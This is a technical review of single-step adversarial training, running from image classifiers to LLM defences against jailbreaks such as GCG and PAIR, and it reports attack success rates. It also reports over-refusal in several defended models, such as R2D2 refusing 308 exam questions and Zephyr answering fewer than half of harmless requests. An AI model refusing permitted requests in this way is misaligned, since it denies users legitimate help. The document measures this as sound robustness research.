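The evidence for reliability is also limited. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In a further test run, the network collapsed five times in 31 epochs, used up its resets and ended at about 7.5%. Another network, trained without resets, kept high PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images after it had lost its robustness on the test set, so monitoring would not have caught the loss.

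### Fine-tuning a robust network

If collapse depends on where the weights can go, restricting their movement should help. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned image transformers that had already had adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. They used plain FGSM with no random start or penalty. The table shows the largest budget at which training on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, remained stable:

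| Weights that fine-tuning changes | Largest stable budget |
|---|---|
| All | 8/255 |
| Small added layers | 12/255 |
| Bias terms and the final layer | 16/255 |
| Final layer only | 32/255 (the largest tested) |

Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a Swin Transformer on five datasets with FGSM and with PGD-7. Under PGD-10, the FGSM models were on average 0.39 points less robust at 4/255 and 1.39 points less robust at 8/255, but fine-tuning them took a quarter of the time. On the two datasets tested with AutoAttack, the average gap was at most 0.5 points. Adding GradAlign increased the fine-tuning time by 51% and left average robustness unchanged.

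Training only the final layer leaves the network's features fixed, so FGSM training can't create a noise-sensitive filter like the one Andriushchenko and Flammarion found. But fine-tuning all the weights was also stable at 8/255, so the starting point or the architecture must matter too. When Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch for comparison, training did collapse at 8/255, but they used a ResNet-50 because training a transformer from scratch required too much compute.

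Pretraining alone does not seem to prevent the collapse. According to Mehouachi and Jabari, the ImageNet runs in which plain FGSM collapsed at 6/255 also started from pretrained weights. Zhao and Bagchi's networks had learned during pretraining to resist attacks, which may be the decisive difference. Fine-tuning the same architecture with the same settings, once from ordinary pretrained weights and once from robust ones, would test this directly.

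### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of one process. An attack of fixed length leaves nearby points untested, and an easy feature can let the network reduce its training loss by fitting only the tested ones. The loss surface then curves, first around images with small margins, and the gradient at the starting point no longer predicts well how the loss changes nearby. Collapses need not all begin with the same feature or the same group of weights.

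The accounts disagree about whether the network uses information carried by the perturbation. A simple test would be to add an FGSM perturbation made for a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog. If the perturbation carries a class signal, as the backdoor account holds, a collapsed network should become more likely to classify the dog as a cat. If the loss has only become curved around each image separately, the cat perturbation should act much like random noise. Self-fitting is harder to test this way because the information need not be specific to a class.

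Explanations conflict more sharply over whether training pushes the weights towards the collapse or merely fails to stop them drifting there. Ortiz-Jiménez's group suggests a push, since easy features help the network lower its loss. Pan describes a random drift, but his plain FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, and he accepts that their drift has a persistent direction. That looks more like a push, although a shared learning-rate schedule could also explain the timing. One could test this by restarting many copies from a checkpoint shortly before the collapse, each with a different batch order. Random drift should move the copies in different directions and at different times, while a push from the loss should move most of them the same way.

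It is also unclear how many weights are involved. The backdoor account attributes the collapse to a few outlier weights, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tiny network a single filter was responsible. Pan restored the layers that had changed most, which held the top 20% of the change, to their values before the collapse. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. Pan concludes that the damage is widespread. But restoring whole layers is a coarse test, and the largest changes need not be in the largest weights. Restoring only the outlier weights in the same network would show whether they cause the collapse or just accompany it.

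## 2020–2026: Single-step training that keeps a clean loss

Most remedies for catastrophic overfitting train only on attacked images. Another group of methods penalises differences between the network's outputs at two related inputs, as logit pairing and TRADES do with multi-step attacks. Two of these methods, GAT and NuAT, also reintroduce the clean loss of 2014, which is the only part of their training loss that uses the labels.

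### Penalising the signs of masking

In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) looked for signs that distinguish a robust network from one that resists only FGSM. They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with FGSM and once with PGD. In the PGD-trained network, different attacks on an image led to similar logits, and the loss rose steadily with the size of the perturbation. In the FGSM-trained network, these logits diverged partway through training, and the loss no longer rose steadily with perturbation size.

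They turned these signs into three penalties, each of which they added to the FGSM loss in a separate method:

- **Iterative.** This is the squared distance between an image's logits after FGSM and after an iterative attack. Computing it for one image per batch was enough.
- **Random start.** This is the same distance between the FGSM and R+FGSM versions of every image.
- **Size.** This compares the loss under a small FGSM perturbation, L_low, with the loss under the full one, L_high:

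$$L_{\text{high}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{low}} - \tau L_{\text{high}}\big)$$

They set τ to 0.6 on CIFAR-10. In the earlier one-pixel example, the loss is 0 after a full step and 1 after a half step. The size penalty is then 1, although the FGSM loss is zero. But the penalty also affects networks that are truly robust. If the loss is 0.5 at every perturbation size, the attack achieves nothing, yet the penalty is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This may be one reason why it worked least well of the three:

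| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on part of each batch | 94.04% | 0.01% | 77.10% | 2.84% |
| Iterative penalty | 84.68% | 46.81% | 61.60% | 30.52% |
| Random-start penalty | 83.51% | 49.07% | 61.56% | 30.35% |
| Size penalty | 80.95% | 40.13% | 67.87% | 27.67% |
| PGD | 86.30% | 47.92% | 68.18% | 33.72% |
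| TRADES | 86.92% | 49.92% | 67.32% | 34.34% |

The perturbation budget is 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the random-start penalty gave about the same robustness as the multi-step methods but lower clean accuracy. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, all three penalties fell at least three points short of PGD training.

The penalties, rather than the extra attacks, produced the gain. On MNIST, training with one iterative example per batch gave 88.76% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with the penalty and 0.97% without it. Without the penalty, robustness improved little until at least 40% of the batch came from the iterative attack.

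Vivek and Babu count one forward and backward pass for the attack in the random-start method, but it needs two because FGSM and R+FGSM compute their gradients at different points. The size penalty needs only one because its two perturbations have the same signs.

None of the three penalised losses contains a clean term. The failed FGSM baseline does contain one, because it typically leaves half of each batch clean. In these experiments, a clean loss was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

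### Guided adversarial training

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, began with a stronger test attack. It raises the margin by which the best wrong class beats the true one, and at first also pushes the attacked output away from the clean one:

$$\max_{k \ne y} p_k(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

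The distance term gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already changed, which helps the search settle on a promising direction early. Its weight λ falls from 50 to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, and the remaining steps optimise only the margin. On a wide network trained with the group's own defence, accuracy was 55.10% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD and 50.76% under this attack, close to the 50.27% under AutoAttack.

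The defence, guided adversarial training (GAT), uses the same distance term but replaces the margin with cross-entropy. One training step goes as follows:

1. Add or subtract ε/2 at random from each pixel of the clean image. (This is the CIFAR-10 setting.)
2. At this noisy image, compute the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the squared distance between its probabilities and those of the clean image. In every other iteration, leave out the distance.
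3. Move every pixel by ε along the gradient's sign and clip the result to the budget, which gives x′.
4. Update the weights on

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

The noise gives the distance term a usable gradient, as in virtual adversarial training. The final loss resembles that of TRADES but uses a squared distance instead of the KL divergence.

These are the main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

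| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 82.83% | 46.41% | 43.12% |
| GAT | 80.49% | 53.13% | 47.30% |
| PGD | 82.67% | 47.35% | 44.57% |
| TRADES | 81.73% | 52.39% | 48.75% |

GAT was slightly ahead of TRADES under PGD-20 but 1.5 points behind under AutoAttack. Its lead over PGD training depended on a weak baseline. A year later, the same group reported 48.75% under AutoAttack for a better-trained PGD network, above GAT's 47.30%. The GAT network also seems to have come from an unusually good run. Its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 53.08%, while six reruns ranged from 51.70% to 52.35%.

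The most informative experiment changed the attack and the training loss separately:

| Terms in the attack | Training loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and distance | Clean loss and distance | 80.49% | 47.30% |
| Cross-entropy | Clean loss and distance | 80.05% | 44.21% |
| Cross-entropy and distance | Clean loss and adversarial loss | 90.21% | 32.29% |
| Margin and distance | Margin and distance | 23.22% | 10.98% |

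The third row uses the 2014 mixed loss with a better attack. Replacing its adversarial loss with the distance penalty raised robust accuracy by 15 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 10. The better attack helped by only three points.

### The nuclear norm

The same group soon criticised its own penalty. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, argued that the squared distance restricts the outputs equally in every direction, which is more than robustness requires and costs accuracy. Their new method, nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), looks at the whole batch together. Let D be the matrix of differences between attacked and clean logits, with one row per image and one column per class. NuAT trains on the clean loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of D, which is the sum of its singular values:

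$$\|D\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

The singular values of D are the square roots of the eigenvalues of DᵀD, and they measure the size of D along a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares sum to the total squared distance over the batch.

Take two images and two classes, and suppose that an attack changes one logit of each image by 1:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

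In matrix A the attack changes a different class for each image, and in matrix B it changes the same class for both. The total squared distance is 2 in both cases. A has singular values 1 and 1, which gives a nuclear norm of 2, while B has singular values √2 and 0, which gives a nuclear norm of about 1.41. For the same total change, training therefore penalizes changes that the images share less heavily than changes that differ between images, while an attack that raises the norm spreads its effects over more classes.

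The penalties also differ for small changes. If every entry shrinks to a tenth of its size, the squared distance falls to a hundredth but the nuclear norm falls only to a tenth. The nuclear norm therefore keeps pushing the outputs together after the squared distance has almost stopped doing so.

NuAT adds the nuclear norm to the attack as well, in every other batch. On CIFAR-10, it compared with the multi-step methods as follows:

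| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 80.49% | 47.30% | 85.17% | 50.12% |
| NuAT | 81.01% | 49.24% | 85.30% | 50.81% |
| NuAT, averaged weights | 82.21% | 50.75% | 85.29% | 53.36% |
| PGD | 81.12% | 48.75% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 81.47% | 49.06% | 85.48% | 53.80% |

On the smaller network, NuAT matched the multi-step methods, PGD training and TRADES, with a single attack step. On the wider network, it beat PGD training only with weight averaging, which PGD training did not use in this comparison, and it remained behind TRADES. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.96%, compared with 31.66% for TRADES and 32.98% for PGD training.

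The paper's *Supplementary Material* (2021) reports that training the wide network took 5.4 hours with NuAT, 45 with TRADES and 59 with PGD. NuAT was eleven times faster than PGD partly because its attack cut the time per epoch to a third, and partly because it trained for 55 epochs instead of 200.

The penalty's weight does not carry over between datasets. NuAT usually uses λ = 4, but Teymourian and colleagues found that training with this value collapsed on datasets with more than about ten classes, so they used λ = 1. Part of the reason may be that the nuclear norm can be larger when there are more classes. For a given total squared distance, it can increase by a factor of up to √r, where r is the number of nonzero singular values. This factor can reach 10 with 100 classes, compared with about 3.2 with ten.

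### Both penalties, measured from the clean image

Pan, whose measurements of weight drift bear on the causes of the collapse, combined the two penalties in the method to which he applied his resets. For a batch of B images with clean logits Z_c and attacked logits Z_a, the loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

where z_c and z_a are the logits of a single image, and the loss averages over images. Both weights rise during training, on CIFAR-10 to γ = 4 and m = 2.5. The attack starts from noise of ±ε/2, takes one step of ε and clips the result to the budget.

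Matrix B above is the more concentrated of the two and has the lower nuclear norm, which contradicts Pan's statement that the norm penalises differences concentrated in a few directions. The two penalties complement each other in another way, because the squared distance acts mainly on the largest differences and the nuclear norm still acts on small ones.

On CIFAR-100, three runs without the nuclear norm term averaged 25.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the term with γ = 4, the weight that suited CIFAR-10, reduced accuracy to 11.20%. With γ = 1.25 and a larger m, accuracy was 27.15%, so the term added at most about 1.5 points when well tuned.

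Because the attack has a random start, computing the clean logits takes a third forward pass, in addition to those on the noisy and attacked images. Pan's training runs took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD training.

Comparing the attacked logits with those of the noisy image saves computation, because the attack has already computed the latter, but Pan argues that it leads to gradient masking. The noisy and attacked images lie at either end of the attack's step, so the network can lower the penalty by flattening the loss in exactly the direction that the attack uses. He reports that this destroyed the network's robustness.

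His results do not support this. A run that used the noisy starting point reached 49.85% under AutoAttack, while the four runs with the clean image and resets reached 50.19–50.61%. Three other two-pass runs, with heavier penalties, ended between 5% and 8%, so the danger may depend on the penalty's weight. The argument also applies in part to the clean image. That image stays fixed, but the attacked image still depends on the weights, and the penalty vanishes whenever the attack stops changing the output.

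### Does a clean loss prevent the collapse or hide it?

The evidence that GAT and NuAT protect against collapse comes from repeated runs. None of the six GAT reruns collapsed, and the loss under FGSM stayed close to the loss under PGD throughout training. Across repeated NuAT runs, the standard deviation was only 0.29 points under Sriramanan and colleagues' margin attack. When the group trained ten networks with R+FGSM for comparison, five ended with no robustness.

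These methods differ from R+FGSM training in both their penalties and their clean loss, but it is probably the penalties, more than the clean loss, that keep training stable. Vivek and Babu's networks stayed robust with a penalty and no clean loss, while the mixed loss did badly even with GAT's stronger attack. The attack also matters, since catastrophic overfitting returned when Sriramanan's group kept NuAT's training loss but gave the nuclear norm too little weight in the attack.

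A clean loss may also make the collapse more likely because, as Sriramanan and colleagues point out, both the clean and the adversarial loss can fall when the single-step attack becomes harmless. For example, if a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack, the GAT loss with λ = 10 is 0.22 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.02. If the network instead gives 0.95 at both points, the loss is 0.05, even if a multi-step attack could find a nearby point where the probability is 0.01.

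Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs without resets avoided collapse, with clean accuracy of 79.84% and 79.28% and an average of 50.67% under AutoAttack. The two that collapsed had higher clean accuracy, 92.58% and 92.37%, but ended at only 7.57% and 7.48% under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was close to the 92.30% of an ordinary ResNet-18 with no defence in the GAT experiments. Once the attack had stopped working, the penalties had nothing to act on and the method was in effect ordinary training.

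Sriramanan's group noticed that the clean loss drops suddenly when NuAT's attack weakens, and used this drop as a warning sign in a hybrid method. The method divides the clean loss on each batch by the previous epoch's average and switches to a two-step attack for that batch if the ratio is below a threshold. The check needs no held-out images and almost no extra computation, because training already calculates the clean loss. Methods that train only on attacked images would need an extra forward pass to calculate it.

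On the wide CIFAR-10 network, 80 epochs of hybrid training with averaged weights gave 85.40% clean accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.96%, 1.2 points higher than with TRADES, and training took less than a quarter of the time. The threshold rose from 0.9 to 1.1 during the run, so by the end a batch could trigger the stronger attack even when its clean loss was slightly above average. Two-step attacks made up 32 of the 80 epochs. Much of the gain may therefore come from training more often on a stronger attack, and only some from catching collapses early.

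## 2016–2026: Word embeddings and language models

Researchers first applied single-step adversarial training to text in 2016, again to reduce ordinary errors. Once developers had chat models to defend, resistance to attack became the main aim, and the clean loss became a separate loss on ordinary conversations.

### A gradient step on word embeddings

An attack can raise a pixel from 100 to 101 and still have an image, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A text classifier receives each word as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that word's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Moving every entry slightly along the gradient gives a vector that doesn't represent any word.

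Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, moved the attack one layer further in. A network's first layer turns each word into an embedding, a list of a few hundred real numbers, and these can change by any amount. One training step goes as follows:

1. Normalise the embeddings so that each of their dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1, counting common words more heavily.
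2. Join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to s and rescale it to length ε, which gives the perturbation r.
4. Update the weights on the clean loss plus the adversarial loss, L(θ, s, y) + L(θ, s + r, y).

Apart from a factor of two, this loss is the 2014 mixed loss with α = 0.5 and an L2 attack. Without normalisation, the network could make the perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings, as the 2014 maxout network did with its hidden layers. A perturbation of size ε = 5 worked well on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. An average review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so the perturbation's L2 norm is about 2% of that of s.

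The altered vector still matches no real text, and an attacker normally can't reach the embedding layer. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow therefore proposed the method purely as a regulariser. These are their error rates on 25,000 test reviews:

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Clean loss only | 7.39% |
| Random perturbation | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Random perturbation, with unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
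| Virtual adversarial, with unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

Adversarial training removed about 295 errors. Random noise removed only a sixth as many, whereas on MNIST it had given more than four-fifths of the improvement from adversarial training. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) repeated the comparison and found a smaller gap, with 6.12% error for adversarial training and 6.74% for noise.

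Adversarial training also changed the embeddings. Before training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", probably because the two words appear in similar sentences. Afterwards it was the nineteenth. Training had pushed the two words apart so that a small change to the embeddings should no longer reverse the meaning of a review.

The balance between the losses still mattered. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of review snippets with about 9,600 labelled examples and nearly eight million unlabelled ones, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the loss on unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on labelled text. Adding the adversarial loss on labelled examples reduced the error to 16.6%.

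### FreeLB

By 2019, most text classifiers started from a large pretrained network such as BERT or RoBERTa, which developers then fine-tuned for one task. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, added a multi-step attack to the fine-tuning:

1. Add random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives both the weight gradient and the input gradient.
3. Store the weight gradient and move the perturbation one step along the input gradient, within an L2 budget.
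4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K passes, then update the weights once on the average of the stored gradients.

Unlike free adversarial training, FreeLB computes every attack step with the current weights, which requires K passes per update. It has no clean loss, although its first pass uses an input with only random noise added.

FreeLB used K = 2 or 3 gradient steps on the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. It discards the last perturbation it computes, so with K = 2 it trains on the input with random noise added and on a point one gradient step away. This is close to single-step training with a random start.

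FreeLB raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. For RoBERTa, the median score over five runs rose from 67.57 to 71.12 on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, and from 85.61 to 88.13 on RTE, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. RTE scores varied by more than a point between runs.

Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with PGD, free training and YOPO, which repeats part of the attack in the first layers only. None of these is an ordinary single-step method, although free training comes close. FreeLB had the highest median on all eight tasks, but some margins were small. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, FreeLB scored 92.60 and the other two attacks in that comparison scored about 92.5. In a separate comparison of individual networks, FreeLB and PGD tied at 91.17 on MRPC, a paraphrase test, below the 91.67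 from ordinary fine-tuning.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives a more direct argument for taking one step. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, single-step and multi-step perturbations had the same direction in more than 90% of the embedding dimensions, so the method computes only one gradient and starts from the previous epoch's perturbation. But the measurement used networks with ordinary or PGD training, so it can't rule out catastrophic overfitting, which makes the two attacks diverge during single-step training.

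Robustness in embedding space doesn't necessarily protect a model against changes to the words themselves. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that adversarial training on embeddings has had limited success against real text attacks. Other researchers attribute this to training perturbations that don't resemble those attacks. Some later methods therefore keep each perturbed embedding within the region spanned by a word's synonyms.

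### Refusals and the utility loss

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round this training. Adversarial training on actual jailbreak text is slow because each example requires a search over discrete words. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings instead. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises three terms:

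$$-\alpha_t \log p(y \mid x + \delta) \;+\; \alpha_a \log p(\hat y \mid x + \delta) \;-\; \alpha_u \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Here x is a harmful request, δ is a perturbation that makes a harmful reply ŷ more likely, and y is a refusal.

- **The toward loss** rewards the refusal under the perturbation.
- **The away loss** penalises the harmful reply under the same perturbation.
- **The utility loss** is the ordinary training loss on an unperturbed conversation, with request x_u and helpful reply y_u.

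The weights were 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the utility loss had half of the total weight, as the clean loss did in 2014. But the 2014 clean loss uses the same images as the adversarial loss, while the utility loss uses different requests with different correct answers. This makes the utility loss harder to omit. An image classifier that always gives the same answer is still penalised by the adversarial loss, because it is wrong on most adversarial examples, but only the utility loss penalises a chat model that always refuses, because refusing is right for every harmful request.

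The away loss has no lower limit, and models stopped answering ordinary requests when training pushed it too low. Xhonneux's group therefore set a cut-off below which the loss has little effect.

A second method, CAPO, needs no utility data. It trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful reply more strongly than the original model did, by a fixed target amount. The comparison with the original model limits how far the trained model can drift.

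Both methods take ten attack steps. The group tested them on 40 harmful requests with several attacks, mainly GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. It also tested them on 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style, such as "Tell me a story". The table shows the results for GCG and PAIR. R2D2 is an earlier method that trains on adversarial text.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
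|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Original | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings carried over to attacks on text, but unevenly. CAT made Phi-3-Mini refuse a third of the harmless requests and gave no protection against PAIR.

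R2D2's over-refusal had gone unnoticed because common benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, are usually run without chat formatting. R2D2 scored 61.7 on MMLU without this formatting, slightly above the original Zephyr model, but it refused 308 of the questions when the formatting was added. The original model refused none. R2D2 was trained with a utility loss, so including such a loss does not guarantee that a model will avoid over-refusal.

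R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to make one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO each need 20. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 300 times as many passes for R2D2 as for CAPO, and their figures imply about 700 times as many as for CAT.

### Latent adversarial training

The perturbation can also be applied to a model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed four layers spread through the model, each with its own L2 budget. They hoped that deeper layers, which represent more abstract features, would be a better place to remove unwanted behaviour.

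Like CAT's, their loss combines toward and away losses under the perturbation with a benign loss without it. For Llama 2, the benign loss was the ordinary training loss on helpful replies. For Llama 3, it was the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the trained model's, which preserved the model's abilities better. Like virtual adversarial training and TRADES, the KL version uses a model's own predictions as the target, but here the reference model is frozen and the input is clean.

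These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with attack success as a share of requests:

| Training | MMLU | Benign requests answered | PAIR success | GCG success | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 100% | 8.9% | 19.7% | none |
| Refusal training, no perturbation | 63.9% | 100% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Embedding and latent perturbations | 61.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 9 |

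The method lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.6 points but caused almost no extra refusals of benign requests. These requests were similar in style to the harmful ones, so this is a reasonable test. In the group's Llama 2 experiments, R2D2 took more than 700 times as much computation as the method.

### Robustness and over-refusal in 2026

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how training combines the adversarial losses of a batch. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

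$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

which gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3 and τ = 1, the result is 2.43 instead of 2, and the harder example gets 88% of the weight. A smaller τ concentrates the weight further, and WARDEN adjusts it during training. The utility loss stays a plain average, and the number of attack steps stays the same as in the method that WARDEN modifies.

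The table gives the average success rate over four kinds of attack and the share of Xhonneux's 40 harmless requests that the model answered. One version of WARDEN learns τ, and the other solves for it at each step.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, solved | 20.6% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% |
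| Zephyr-7B | CAPO with WARDEN, solved | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, published model | 1.3% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, retrained | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, learned | 0% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT with WARDEN, solved | 4.5% | 100% |

On Mistral, WARDEN halved the attack success rate with almost no downside. Zhang and colleagues describe Llama 3 as the main case where robustness came with over-refusal, but the share of harmless requests answered fell more on Zephyr, from 97.5% to 47.5%. The two CAT models for Llama 3 come from the same method but differ by five percentage points in attack success and 15 in harmless requests answered, so small differences between methods in this table mean little.

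Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argued that earlier latent training used perturbations that were too similar. Their method trains against many perturbations at once, chosen to change the later activations strongly and in different ways by maximising the nuclear norm of the changes. NuAT uses the same norm to compare clean and attacked outputs. The utility loss is a KL divergence from the original model's predictions, but it is no longer strictly a clean loss because the new model's input is perturbed even on ordinary requests.

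The table gives the average harmfulness score over seven kinds of jailbreak (lower is better), and then the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4 / 5.6% | 15.7 / 10.0% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| Targeted latent training | 10.2 / 21.5% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 16.7% | 7.2 / 29.9% | 12.1 / 3.6% |
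| DAT | 8.7 / 15.4% | 6.3 / 27.4% | 10.9 / 3.3% |
| Target-free | 4.1 / 12.5% | 4.2 / 19.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

The new method was the most robust on all three models and refused the fewest harmless requests on two of them, but every defence at least roughly doubled such refusals. Sheshadri's group had found almost no extra refusals on Llama 3, probably because its harmless requests were further from the boundary with harmful ones. The new method was also trained on 1,000 requests from the benchmark used to measure over-refusal, though not on the test requests themselves, so it may refuse harmless requests more often on other sensitive topics.

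In a separate experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most varied perturbations made the model as robust as training on all 512. Fine-tuning without perturbations reached the lowest training loss but left the model much more vulnerable.

### One attack step or ten

Most of these methods search for the perturbation in several steps, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) likewise describes PGD as the usual choice. Xhonneux and colleagues did test a single-step version of CAPO on Gemma-2B, with one step as long as the whole budget:

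| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.9% | 41.5% | 70% |
| CAPO, ten steps | 37.5% | 37.1% | 17.5% |
| CAPO, one step | 36.4% | 36.5% | 7.5% |

The single-step model was slightly worse on ordinary questions and more robust to GCG, though only by four of the 40 requests. By the group's method of counting passes, using one step would cut CAPO's total computation by three-quarters but CAT's by only about half, because CAT spends much of its computation on utility data.

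This is encouraging but weak evidence that single-step training is safe for chat models. It covers one small model and one attack, GCG, which relies on the model's gradients, and masking could make those gradients unreliable. A multi-step attack on the single-step model's embeddings would be a direct check and take little compute. In the group's other tests, success under such attacks correlated with success under GCG at 0.99, though the reported p-value implies only four models.

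ReFAT gives a different reason to doubt that many steps are necessary. It calculates its perturbation from average activations, without any gradient steps. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it was still about as robust as targeted latent training, and all three models refused fewer harmless requests with it. The two methods also use different kinds of perturbation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of steps. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted with untargeted perturbations, but their jailbreak results don't include a single-step version of either.

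## 2026: Single-step and multi-step training compared under equal conditions

Whether a single-step method appears to match PGD depends on how well the PGD baseline was trained. GAT, for example, beat the PGD baseline in its own paper but not the better-trained one that the same group reported a year later.

Comparing results across papers is harder still. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 43.21% for FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) and 44.04% for the PGD network from Mądry's group. The first is an 18-layer network and the second a much wider one with 34 layers, and their training schedules also differ, so the 0.8-point gap is weak evidence about the attacks. Extra training images can make a larger difference. Two entries from the same 2020 paper use the same architecture, but one reaches 57.20% without extra data and the other 65.88% with it.

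### The FastAT Benchmark

In April 2026 Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark to remove these differences. They rewrote more than twenty training methods in one codebase and ran each three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images. In every run they trained an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation, and without extra or synthetic images. After each epoch they measured accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), and they used the best checkpoint for the final tests.

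These are selected results for CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 |
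| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% ± 0.15 | 2,876 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

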